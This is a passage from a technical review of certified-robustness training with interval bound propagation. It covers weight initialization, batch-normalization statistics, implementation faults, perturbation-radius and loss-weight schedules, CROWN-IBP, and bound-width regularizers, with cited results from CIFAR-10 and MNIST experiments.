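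Rescaling doesn't change the tightness ratio either, as Mao, Müller and colleagues proved for deep linear networks. Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the bound width itself, which rescaling does reduce.

Changing the signs of the weights could tighten the bounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that IBP is exact for two linear layers if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition but greatly limit what a network can represent. Other sign patterns also work, but if all the weights are non-zero and the product of the two layers is a d × d matrix, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely (999 of 250,000 for d = 500). An initialization with exact bounds would therefore fix most of these signs before training.

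The optimizer also affects how long the initial gain lasts. Mao and colleagues train with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, at a learning rate of 0.0005. Its first step moves a weight by about 0.0005, provided the gradient is well above Adam's small stabilizing constant. In a layer with n = 576, the average absolute weight under IBP initialization is 0.0035, so the step is about 14% of that. In the fully connected layer with n = 32,768, the average is only 0.00006, so a single step can make a typical weight about eight times as large and raise the layer's gain from 1 to about 8. These figures are again calculated, not measured, but they suggest that a good starting scale needs something to maintain it during training.

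### Evidence from training runs

The theory predicts that initial weights with larger gains make IBP training harder. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by replacing the default weights with Kaiming weights. Verified error rose from 67.01 ± 0.29% to 68.07 ± 0.30%.

The difference of 1.06 percentage points, or about 106 test images, is more than three times either spread and in the predicted direction. It also contradicts the usual advice to prefer Kaiming's rule for ReLU networks. But the effect is small compared with the change in the weights. Before any normalization, the bounds after six layers are 132 times as wide with Kaiming weights as with the default (Gaussian version), or 216 times as wide (uniform version). Training evidently compensated for most of that difference.

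The comparison tests a larger gain against a moderately large one, so it doesn't directly measure the benefit of reducing the gain to 1. Shi and colleagues ran a closer test on TinyImageNet with ResNeXt, an architecture with residual connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output). The IBP initialization helped in the early epochs. An early advantage would be expected from a change to the starting scale, since later updates increasingly determine the weights. It is weaker evidence about the final network, and in their CIFAR-10 ablation the initialization alone did not improve the result.

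### Later work on initialization

No later scheme appears to have replaced this one for IBP-based training. Every certified method in CTBENCH starts from it, including CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues still used it in 2026 in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduces AD-CERT. This method combines the IBP loss with training on the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher network. The paper reports the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five standard settings, including 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. AD-CERT builds on CTBENCH, and the paper's review of earlier work credits Shi and colleagues with the initialization and mentions no replacement.

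This wide adoption is little evidence of how much the initialization helps, because papers that use it for every certified method have no run without it for comparison. Some authors treat it as a possible confounder. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), most purely adversarial runs start from PyTorch's default weights, but the runs used to compare IBP bounds start from the IBP initialization. If the initializations differed, a difference in final bound width could come partly from the starting weights rather than the training loss.

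Researchers have also studied initialization for 1-Lipschitz networks, a different family of certified networks. These networks limit how fast their output can change as their input changes, so a large enough margin between classes proves robustness without interval bounds. In the AD-CERT comparison, a 1-Lipschitz design called SortNet had a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT.

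*1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) analyses two types of layer that enforce the 1-Lipschitz limit by rescaling their weights. The rescaling cancels the initial variance, so making the starting weights larger or smaller has no effect on the output. The paper approximates the variance of each rescaled weight by an upper bound of 1/d, where d is the number of outputs. Putting this into the signal formula gives a factor of n/(2d) per layer, where n is the number of inputs. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the variance therefore falls by at least half, and Juston and colleagues conclude that the signal decays to zero in deep networks of this kind. Practitioners can't prevent this by changing the initial scale, as they could in an IBP-trained network, because the architecture fixes the scale.

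## Placing batch normalization and choosing its statistics

The IBP initialization stops the bounds from widening, but it also lets the clean signal fade from layer to layer. Batch normalization restores that signal. For each neuron of a fully connected layer, or each channel of a convolution, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s over the current batch of images. It then replaces every value h with

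a · (h − μ)/s + b,

where a and b are a learned scale and shift that normally start at 1 and 0.

### How bounds pass through it

Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from the unperturbed images and apply them to both ends of each interval. For an interval with centre c and half-width r, this gives

new centre = a · (c − μ)/s + b, new half-width = |a| · r/s.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation s of 0.05 over the batch, and one of its intervals is [0.05, 0.25]. With scale a = 1 and shift b = 0, normalization maps the interval to [−1, 3]. Its width grows from 0.2 to 4, and a neuron that would have been active is now unstable. Normalization narrows an interval only if s is larger than |a|.

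With μ and s fixed, normalization is an affine map on each neuron separately, so it adds no looseness of its own. Merging it into the weights of the preceding layer would give the same interval. During training, perturbing an image would also change the batch's mean and standard deviation, but the bounds do not account for this. At test time μ and s are constants, so the certificate is sound.

Normalization also prevents training from narrowing the bounds just by shrinking the weights, which reduces the widths and the clean signal together. It cancels that shrinkage, so a layer's normalized bounds get narrower only if the clean signal grows relative to the width or the learned scale falls. Shi and colleagues give a similar reason for combining normalization with their penalty on bound width, which training could otherwise satisfy by making the network's outputs small.

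### Which layers to normalize

Shi et al. apply batch normalization to every layer except the output layer. Earlier work on certified training, including papers by Gowal et al. and Zhang et al., normalized only some layers of some models. One earlier version of CNN-7 normalized the convolutions but not the hidden fully connected layer.

The fully connected layer has the largest difference gain in the network, and it feeds the output layer directly, so no later normalization can correct its scale. In the ablation by Shi and colleagues, normalizing only the convolutions brought little or no benefit, and most of the improvement came from also normalizing the fully connected layer.

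When batch normalization follows an affine layer, the layer's bias has no effect because subtracting the mean removes it. The learned shift b replaces that bias, and the certified loss pushes it only downward for unstable neurons, so training still favors switching neurons off.

### Centring and scaling separately

Batch normalization centres values by subtracting the mean and scales them by dividing by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CNN-7, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the 160-epoch schedule. Subtracting the active and inactive shares from the total gives the unstable shares below.

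| Centring | Scaling | Active (%) | Inactive (%) | Unstable (%) | Clean error (%) | Verified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.37 | 90.57 | 2.06 | 57.36 | 69.91 ± 0.31 |
| Yes | No | 13.48 | 84.73 | 1.79 | 55.36 | 68.07 ± 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 16.94 | 80.40 | 2.66 | 54.41 | 67.78 ± 0.46 |
| Yes | Yes | 21.30 | 75.90 | 2.80 | 51.72 | 65.58 ± 0.30 |

Centring alone lowers verified error by 1.84 percentage points, scaling alone by 2.13, and both together by 4.33, which is roughly the sum of the separate effects. With both, the share of active neurons almost triples and the unstable share barely changes, but three quarters of the neurons are still inactive.

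The errors in the last row match those of Shi and colleagues' complete method, so these networks evidently also used the IBP initialization and the regularizers. The experiment therefore measures what normalization adds to those techniques, which may differ from its effect in plain IBP training.

Centring makes it harder for a neuron to become inactive for every image in a batch. Its centred values average zero over the batch, so unless they are all equal, some are positive, and with b = 0 the neuron is active for at least one image. To switch it off completely, training has to push b below the negative of the largest scaled value, which is typically about 2.6 standard deviations below zero for bell-shaped values over 128 images. Without centring, a shift in any earlier layer could also push the neuron below zero for every image.

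With the same weights and no shift, scaling leaves every neuron in the same state, because dividing both ends of an interval by a positive number doesn't change their signs. It must therefore affect the inactive share by changing training. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes optimization easier, so training is less likely to reduce the loss by switching off most of the neurons. The results in the table are consistent with this conjecture but don't test it.

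Normalization can't restore a network that has already collapsed. If a whole layer outputs zero for every image, each neuron in the next layer has the same value throughout the batch. Subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the output is the learned shift b for every image.

### Does normalization cancel the IBP initialization?

Rescaling a layer's weights rescales its clean values and its intervals by the same factor, which batch normalization then divides out. The IBP initialization differs from other Gaussian schemes only in scale, so normalization should cancel its effect before training begins.

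The table below shows this for the hidden layers of CNN-7 that follow a normalized layer. It assumes that clean values are normally distributed, so ReLU reduces their variance from 1 to about 0.34. The growth columns give the factor by which width increases from one normalized layer to the next.

| Fan-in n | s, PyTorch default | s, IBP initialization | Width growth, default | Width growth, IBP initialization |
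|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0.34 | 0.061 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| 1,152 | 0.34 | 0.043 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.34 | 0.0081 | 134 | 124 |

Without normalization, the IBP initialization would keep the growth at 1, but batch normalization undoes this by dividing by the very small s that the initialization produces. The remaining difference of about 8% arises because PyTorch's default weights are uniform and the IBP weights are Gaussian. By the last hidden layer, the normalized bounds are roughly 120 million times as wide as the input with default weights and 70 million times as wide with IBP weights.

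Shi and colleagues acknowledge that normalization may weaken the effect of their initialization, but they argue from measurements that it doesn't eliminate the effect. They trained a fully normalized CNN-7 from each set of starting weights and recorded the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's bound width to the input's.

| Starting weights | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 16.29 | 13.08 | 11.90 |
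| IBP initialization | 11.56 | 11.97 | 11.24 |

If these are natural logarithms, the bounds with default weights were about 113 times as wide in the first epoch and about twice as wide by the fourth. Shi and colleagues don't explain why the initial gap is so large, so the explanations below are inferences.

One possible cause is the small constant, 0.00001 by default in PyTorch, that normalization adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With IBP weights, the fully connected layer has a clean variance of only about 0.000065, so the constant does narrow the bounds there, but only by about 7%.

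The difference could also depend on where the widths were measured. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the symbol in this comparison stands for the width before normalization. At that point, normalization has cancelled the scale of every earlier layer, but not that of the layer being measured. In the fully connected layer, the default weights are on average 45 times as large as the IBP weights. Together with the difference between uniform and Gaussian weights in the five earlier layers, this predicts a ratio of about 68 before training, compared with the measured 113. The predicted logarithms of the widths are 17.5 and 13.3, not far above the measured values. If so, most of the gap would disappear once the layer's own normalization was applied.

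But the two networks should have weights of similar size well before the end of the first epoch. In the fully connected layer, Adam's first step is about eight times the average IBP weight, as calculated earlier, but only 18% of the average default weight. The measurement point can therefore explain the gap only if the figures come from early in that epoch or average over it.

Larger relative updates could produce a more lasting difference. When weights are small, each step replaces more of the random starting values with a component that responds to patterns in the images. This component's contributions to the clean signal add up instead of cancelling, so the signal grows relative to the interval width and the normalized bounds narrow. In a layer with 576 inputs, the first step is about six times as large relative to the average weight under IBP initialization as under the default. If so,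 IBP initialization acts in a normalized network much like a higher learning rate in the first epochs.

The comparison between Kaiming and default weights in the previous section gives this some support. Its baseline was a fully normalized CNN-7, so both schemes should have started with almost the same normalized widths in the hidden layers. Kaiming weights are about 2.4 times as large, which makes the relative updates smaller. They led to a verified error about one percentage point higher. However, the output layer has no normalization, so larger weights there would also have widened the logit intervals. A run that matched the relative step sizes, for example by giving each layer its own learning rate, could separate the two effects.

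Normalization and the IBP initialization together don't prevent bounds from exploding at full radius. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* trained a normalized 18-layer residual network with the IBP initialization on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a combination of adversarial and IBP losses without a ramp. The IBP loss was above 10¹⁷ in the first epoch and fell to 2.67 in the second. The combination uses powers of the two losses, which makes it less sensitive to huge values. Pure IBP training ran into numerical problems in the same setting.

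### Which images supply the statistics

A training step can involve both clean images and adversarial versions of them, and the batch statistics μ and s differ slightly between the two. Plain IBP uses no attack, so the clean batch is the natural choice. SABR, MTL-IBP and similar methods combine IBP with an attack, so the implementer must choose which images to compute the statistics from. Kaulen and colleagues compare the choices made in earlier work, including the original versions of SABR and MTL-IBP.

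| Implementation | Statistics for IBP bounds in training | Statistics at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Clean batch | Clean data |
| SABR, original version | Clean batch | Clean data |
| MTL-IBP, original version | Adversarial batch | Clean and adversarial data |
| *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* | Adversarial batch, or clean batch for pure IBP | Running averages from training |
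| Mao and colleagues | Clean batch, also used for the attack | Population statistics |

Computing the batch statistics from the adversarial images saves a forward pass over the clean ones. In most runs in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that combine an attack with IBP bounds, the network never processes the clean images during training, so the adversarial loss and the IBP bounds share the statistics of the attacked images. Using the clean images' statistics instead keeps μ and s fixed while the attack changes the images.

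At test time, most networks use running averages of μ and s, updated after every training batch. These averages mix statistics computed under different weights. Mao and colleagues cite a finding by Yuxin Wu and Justin Johnson (2021) that running averages lag behind the population statistics, which are those of the full data under the final weights. Mao and colleagues therefore recompute the statistics for testing. This takes only ordinary forward passes, which require much less computation than the robust loss.

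An error in s directly affects certification because the width of each normalized interval is inversely proportional to s. If the stored s is 10% too small, every interval in that channel is about 11% too wide. The clean values are stretched by the same factor, so the error may not change the network's prediction, but it changes the balance between channels. The bounds remain sound for the network with those stored values.

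### Two implementation faults

In reviewing published code, Mao and colleagues found two recurring faults in the handling of batch statistics. They don't name the implementations.

One fault involves gradient accumulation, which allows training with large batches on limited memory. The program splits a batch into parts, computes the gradient on each, and updates the weights once with the total. The faulty versions normalized each part with its own mean and standard deviation, so these statistics came from far fewer examples than the stated batch size.

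The fully connected layer has the noisiest estimates of s. With a batch of 128 images, each of its neurons has only 128 values to estimate s from, whereas a channel of the first convolution has 131,072, one for each position in each image. If the values are normally distributed, the typical error in s is about 6% with 128 images and 12.5% with 32, so splitting the batch into four parts would double the noise in that layer's bound widths. Mao and colleagues avoid this by computing the statistics on the full batch before processing the parts. This adds a forward pass, which takes little compute compared with a full certified training step.

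The other fault is that the statistics changed within a single training step. The code typically used running averages for the attack and the robust loss but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks, even though the weights were the same. According to Mao and colleagues, this prevented training on a mixture of the two losses, so earlier work had to set kappa to zero, which gives the robust loss all the weight. They fix this by computing the statistics once per batch and using them for the attack and every loss.

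Computing the bounds at radius zero is a simple check for this fault. The upper and lower bounds should both equal the logits from an ordinary forward pass, apart from rounding. If they don't, the bound computation and the forward pass are probably using different statistics. The check should run in training mode as well as in test mode, since the fault can disappear when the network switches to stored statistics.

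### Does the choice affect accuracy?

Kaulen and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any of the choices decisively affects performance. In their experiments, they use the CTRAIN library's defaults, which are the MTL-IBP approach for SABR and MTL-IBP, and the clean batch for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

CTRAIN's reruns of published settings offer some indirect evidence of how the choice of statistics affects clean accuracy. The original SABR used clean statistics, while CTRAIN's version follows the adversarial approach. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at 2/255 was 79.24% in the original paper and 79.66% in the rerun. At 8/255, it was 52.38% and 51.67%, respectively. These differences are close to the variation of up to 0.5 percentage points that Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds, so switching statistics evidently didn't change clean accuracy much. The certified accuracies are harder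 to compare because the original used complete verification and the rerun did not.

The reruns also changed the codebase, and Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images in all their experiments instead of the usual 128. These changes could have offset an effect of the statistics. In preliminary tests, they found larger batches made certified training worse. Larger batches give more accurate estimates of μ and s, so noise in the statistics is unlikely to have been the main limit on those runs.

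Mao and colleagues argue that setting the statistics properly is important, but say its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of tuning. With a published IBP configuration for MNIST at 0.3, their implementation reached a certified accuracy of 93.18%, compared with the reported 93.1%, a difference of about eight test images. However, the fixes would be expected to matter little here. Plain IBP involves no attack, and this configuration had no ordinary loss to mix in, so nothing would have changed the statistics within a step.

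They also compared their library with an earlier codebase on CNN-5, a smaller network, using the same hyperparameters, and report that their implementation did better throughout. The comparison includes methods for which the fixes should matter more, but it tests the whole codebase rather than the fixes alone. A direct test would train the same method from several seeds in one codebase and vary only the source of μ and s. SABR and MTL-IBP would be the most informative methods to test because both process attacked images.

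## Scheduling the perturbation radius and the loss weights

Smaller starting weights and batch normalization don't make it safe to train at the full radius from the first step. Gowal and colleagues found the ramp necessary. The preprint of their paper, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), reports that without it, none of the three architectures could train on MNIST at radius 0.4, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. A network that classifies every image as a one has exactly this accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones. At least the best of these runs had evidently collapsed to a constant output.

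Ramping up the radius gradually helps because the certified loss is close to the ordinary loss when the radius is small. While the bounds are narrow, most of the gradient still depends on what the images show, so the network learns to distinguish the classes, and the certified loss pushes it only slightly towards narrower bounds.

Each later increase then starts from weights that already keep the bounds narrow. If the weights are fixed and no neuron changes state, bound width is proportional to the radius. Going from 4.0/255 to 4.1/255 therefore widens the bounds by only 2.5%, which a few updates can correct. Shi and colleagues compare the whole ramp to a computation-heavy search for better initial weights for training at the final radius.

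Training sometimes works without a ramp, as it did for the 18-layer residual network in the previous section, but that run also used an adversarial loss.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The convergence result mentioned earlier comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. It concerns a two-class problem and a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

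f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ · x).

Training changes only the hidden weights wᵣ, which start as standard Gaussian values. The output weights aᵣ are fixed at random values of +1 or −1. The loss is the logistic loss applied to the IBP lower bound on each example's margin. The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assumes that no two training inputs point in the same direction, even after perturbation.

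With n training examples, an n × n matrix H determines how fast gradient flow changes their worst-case margins. Each entry of H is the inner product of two examples' margin gradients. The loss keeps falling as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above zero. A wider network brings H at random initialization closer to its expected value, which is provably positive definite. But H also contains terms proportional to ε and ε², which extra width doesn't remove. This helps explain why the theorem requires a limit on the radius as well as a wide network.

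One of its conditions is that the radius be at most of the order of

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n³),

where d is the number of input coordinates, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected starting H. We can put CIFAR-10 into this formula, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a very small radius, λ₀ cannot exceed d/2, or 1,536. Even with that value and δ close to 1, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, apart from a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The usual radius of 8/255 is nearly 10¹⁵ times as large. On the same assumptions, and with the radius close to zero, the required width is of the order of 10⁴¹ neurons.

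These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but training can also succeed without them, and in practice it does. By contrast, Wang and colleagues point out that enough width alone guarantees convergence in the theory of ordinary training. The theorem also assumes a fixed radius and random starting weights. It supports starting at a tiny radius but does not show how quickly to increase it.

### Clean warm-up

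The first choice in a schedule is how many epochs to train at radius zero. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used 5,000 steps, which is 160 epochs at their batch size, and Zhang and colleagues used 320 epochs. Shi and colleagues reduced this to one epoch on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and none on MNIST. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to five epochs at radius zero in their 2026 search over training settings, and note that related work had used at most one.

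Clean epochs are faster than IBP epochs; Shi and colleagues timed them at 30.0 and 54.8 seconds, respectively, for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10. Clean epochs do little to tighten the bounds, as noted earlier, but they give the network some ability to tell the classes apart before the certified loss takes effect. The early part of a slow ramp does much the same, which may be why one clean epoch is now enough.

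### Ramp length

Published CIFAR-10 runs shrank from 3,200 epochs to 160 or fewer in about three years. According to Shi and colleagues, Kaidi Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs in 2020, including 900 for the clean warm-up and the ramp. The table gives the other schedules. Its last column is calculated from the batch sizes, except in the first row, where the number comes from the paper.

| CIFAR-10 schedule | Batch size | Clean epochs | Ramp epochs | Total epochs | Weight updates during the ramp |
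|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 1,600 | 160 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 50,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,024 | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 78,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, longer | 128 | 1 | 80 | 160 | 31,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, shorter | 128 | 1 | 20 | 70 | 7,800 |

The 2018 ramp has 20 times as many epochs as the 80-epoch ramp, but only 1.6 times as many weight updates, because its batches are much larger. The shorter ramp therefore saves a lot of computation, since every epoch processes all the images, without an equally large cut in the updates the weights have to adapt to the rising radius. Anyone who copies a schedule but changes the batch size should check the number of updates as well as the number of epochs.

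More updates alone don't guarantee a good result. Gowal and colleagues also trained for 350 epochs with batches of 50, or 350,000 updates, and reached a verified error of 71.70% at 8/255. Their long run reached 68.44% with IBP bounds, but Zhang and colleagues learned from them that this required an additional adversarial training loss, and that the long schedule gave 73.52% without it. It is unclear whether the 350-epoch run used this loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer schedule.

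Zhang and colleagues tested ramps of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and of 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs on MNIST, with many small and medium-sized architectures. They found that CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every length, apart from the convergence failures on short ramps described earlier.

At small radii on MNIST, shorter ramps gave lower verified errors than longer ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, because these networks overfit their training images and a shorter schedule gave them less time to do so.

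### Ramp shape

Gowal et al. and Zhang et al. both used a linear ramp, which is the simplest kind. In their stability experiments, Zhang et al. increased the radius slightly with every batch, which avoids a jump at the start of each epoch.

Shi and colleagues use a smoothed ramp from auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing bounds. They describe the radius as growing exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. An exponential curve can't start at exactly zero, so the description is presumably loose. A fourth-power curve has the right properties: it starts at zero, stays low for a while and can join the straight part without a sudden change in slope. If t is the completed fraction of the ramp, such a schedule is

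radius ÷ final radius = (4t)⁴/13 up to t = 1/4, and (16t − 3)/13 after that.

The table compares the smoothed schedule with a linear ramp over 80 epochs to a final radius of 8/255. The smoothed values depend on the curve being a fourth power.

| Ramp epochs completed | Linear radius (× 1/255) | Smoothed radius (× 1/255) | Smoothed radius, % of final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
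| 15 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.85 | 23.1 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 3.08 | 38.5 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 5.54 | 69.2 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 8.00 | 100 |

The difference between the linear and smoothed ramps is largest where the bounds are loosest. In an untrained CNN-7 with default weights and no normalization, the logit intervals would average about 108,000 in width at the full radius. If the weights stayed fixed, the intervals would be about 1,350 wide after one epoch of the linear ramp and only 0.05 wide after one epoch of the smoothed ramp. After ten epochs, the widths would be 13,500 and about 520. Training would make the actual intervals narrower, but the linear ramp still keeps the certified loss close to the ordinary loss for only a handful of batches, compared with a few epochs for the smoothed ramp.

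Because the smoothed ramp starts slowly, it has to rise faster later. Its straight part rises by 0.123/255 per epoch, 23% faster than the linear ramp. Early on, the smoothed radius grows slowly in absolute terms but quickly in relative terms. Between epochs 10 and 11 it increases by 46%, while the linear radius increases by 10%. This rapid relative growth should do little harm while the intervals are tiny compared with the margins between classes, but it could matter in a network whose bounds are still very loose after ten epochs.

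Shi and colleagues chose the smoothed ramp to stabilize training. All the methods they compare use it, so the comparisons don't measure how much the ramp's shape contributes.

### Final training radius

A certificate at the test radius is valid regardless of the training radius, but the evidence is mixed on whether the training radius should be larger than the test radius.

Gowal and colleagues favour larger training radii. They trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each over a range of radii. The IBP network that performed best at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the one that performed best at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 was trained at 0.4.

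Their account of the CIFAR-10 training radii is inconsistent. The main text gives 2/255 and 8/255, equal to the test radii, but the preprint's appendix puts them 10% higher. Zhang and colleagues also say the original models used the higher values, and they trained at 2.2/255 and 8.8/255 to match. Shi and colleagues tried the same 10% increase on CIFAR-10, found it made little difference and went back to equal radii. But on MNIST they kept the larger training radii, using 0.2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.4 for tests at 0.3.

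Overfitting probably explains much of the disagreement. In one MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained with CROWN-IBP at radius 0.1, the verified error was 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Once nearly every training image is certified at the test radius, minimizing the certified loss brings little further improvement, and a larger training radius makes the task harder again. Other regularization can also help. When Zhang and colleagues added a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the verified test error fell to 3.60% at the same radius.

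On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, even good networks leave about two thirds of the test images uncertified. They probably do poorly on their training images too, so making the task harder is unlikely to help.

A larger training radius can also reduce clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the largest of the original architectures on MNIST with plain IBP. With the same loss weights, its clean error was 1.08% after training at a radius of 0.2 and 2.12% at 0.4. Kaulen and colleagues treat the ratio of the two radii as another setting to tune.

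### Learning-rate decay

All the schedules in this section lower the learning rate only after the ramp ends. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues finished the ramp at step 55,000 and divided the learning rate by ten at steps 60,000 and 90,000. Zhang and colleagues finished at epoch 1,920 and made the same cuts at epochs 2,600 and 3,040. Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs, ended the ramp after epoch 81, and divided the learning rate by five at epochs 120 and 140.

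Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so if the rate fell tenfold in the middle of the ramp, the weights could move only about a tenth as far for each increase in the radius. This would resemble suddenly making the ramp ten times as steep. After the ramp, the task no longer changes, and smaller steps can refine the solution as in ordinary training.

Later cuts may also help on their own. Zhang and colleagues' version of the 3,200-epoch schedule reduced the verified error of plain IBP at 8/255 from 73.52% to 72.68%. It also used smaller batches, so either change could be responsible.

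### Kappa: from the ordinary to the certified loss

Kappa, the weight of the ordinary loss, usually changes during the same epochs as the radius. Gowal and colleagues start it at 1, so that only the ordinary loss counts, and reduce it linearly as the radius rises. They found that this produced more balanced models with higher clean accuracy.

Later papers disagree about the final value of their kappa. Zhang and colleagues give it as 0.5, and Kaulen and colleagues give it as 0. The main text of the original paper, as published, says that a final value of 0.5 worked well on all four datasets, but the appendix of the preprint says that they tried both 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result. A particular published result could therefore come from either setting.

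Zhang and colleagues compared three kappa schedules on the largest of the original architectures. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Kappa, start → end | IBP clean error (%) | IBP verified error (%) | CROWN-IBP clean error (%) | CROWN-IBP verified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 59.41 | 71.22 | 54.02 | 66.94 |
| 1 → 0 | 58.43 | 70.81 | 55.27 | 67.76 |
| 1 → 0.5 | 49.01 | 72.68 | 45.47 | 69.55 |

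The final value matters most. Ending at 0.5 instead of 0 lowers the clean error of IBP by more than nine percentage points and raises its verified error by about two. Zhang and colleagues also tried 11 starting values for each of three final values and found that the starting value had only a minor effect.

When kappa ended at 0, starting it at 1 slightly lowered both errors for IBP and slightly raised both for CROWN-IBP. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that the ordinary loss mainly stabilizes the early epochs, when IBP's bounds are loosest. Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering kappa from 1 to 0 as a safe first choice, and ending higher if clean accuracy matters more. Training can still fail with a positive final kappa. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier, with a verified error of 97.93%, came from a run that ended at 0.5.

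Kappa also changes the effective shape of the ramp. The pressure to narrow the bounds depends roughly on the radius multiplied by the weight of the certified loss, 1 − κ. If the radius rises linearly while kappa falls linearly from 1 to 0, both factors are proportional to t, so the pressure grows like t² and is at 1/16 of its final level after a quarter of the ramp. The smoothed ramp in the table above, with kappa at 0 throughout, starts about as gently, reaching 1/13 at the same point. This may be one reason Shi and colleagues, who use the smoothed ramp, can train without any ordinary loss after the clean epoch.

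### CROWN-IBP as a schedule of bounds

Raising the radius slowly keeps loose bounds from dominating the loss. CROWN-IBP adds another safeguard by using tighter bounds while the network is learning to make its IBP bounds narrow. Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of bound on each margin between the true class and a rival:

margin bound = (1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound.

Both are valid lower bounds, so any weighted average of them is also valid. The weight β normally falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the ramp, after which the method is plain IBP.

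CROWN-IBP first runs IBP to get an interval [l, u] for the input to every hidden ReLU. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], and the lower line is either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever is tighter. Since active and inactive neurons are already linear, the method can work backwards from the output, multiplying the weight matrices together with their signs intact. Contributions that would cancel in the real network can therefore also cancel in the bound.

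In the two-input network at the start, both hidden units are active, so CROWN-IBP would multiply the layers into −2·x2 and compute the exact upper bound of −0.2, whereas IBP computes 0.0. At β = 0.5 the combined bound is −0.1, which is low enough to certify the input.

The advantage fades as training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average difference between the two bounds and found that it was large at the start of the ramp and close to zero by the end. At that point, replacing one bound with the other barely changes the loss.

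They give two main reasons for not using the linear relaxation throughout. First, it slows training. Across their networks, CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP, even though it computes the extra bounds only during the ramp. Second, linear relaxations seem to over-regularize networks at large radii. In an MNIST run that used an older relaxation method, the norm of one layer's weights did not grow, and it began to shrink when the radius reached about 0.2, around the time the verified error started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the verified error did not rise significantly.

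CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the exception, where Zhang and colleagues kept beta at 1 to the end and reached a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.21% for IBP with the same kappa. With CNN-7, Shi and colleagues similarly got 43.61% by keeping beta at 1, compared with 48.28% for the standard version, which ends with IBP. But the 43.61% result required the slower, original form of CROWN-IBP. With loss fusion, a shortcut by Xu and colleagues that avoids computing a separate bound for each class, the error with beta fixed at 1 rose to 60.44%.

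Shi and colleagues set beta to 1 − ε/ε_final, so it depends on the radius instead of the epoch. This makes no difference with a linear ramp, but with the smoothed ramp beta is still about 0.92 after a quarter of the ramp and 0.62 halfway through, so the tighter bounds keep most of the weight for longer.

Tighter bounds early in training seem to matter less when other remedies are in place. In 160-epoch runs at 8/255, with batch normalization after every hidden layer, Shi and colleagues measured a verified error of 66.93% for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and an average of 67.01% for plain IBP on the same schedule.

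## Regularizing bound width and neuron states during the ramp

A slow ramp gives the certified loss time to narrow the bounds, but that loss still rewards switching neurons off. Shi and colleagues add two penalties to it, one for wide bounds and one for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons:

total loss = certified loss + λ · (width penalty + balance penalty).

Both penalties are computed from IBP bounds during the clean warm-up and the ramp. Their weight λ falls to zero as the radius reaches its final value, and the rest of training uses only the certified loss.

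### The width penalty

Let Δ̄ᵢ be the bound width before ReLU in hidden layer i, averaged over the layer's neurons and the images in the batch, and let Δ̄₀ be the width of the input box. With m hidden layers,

width penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ̄₀/Δ̄ᵢ).

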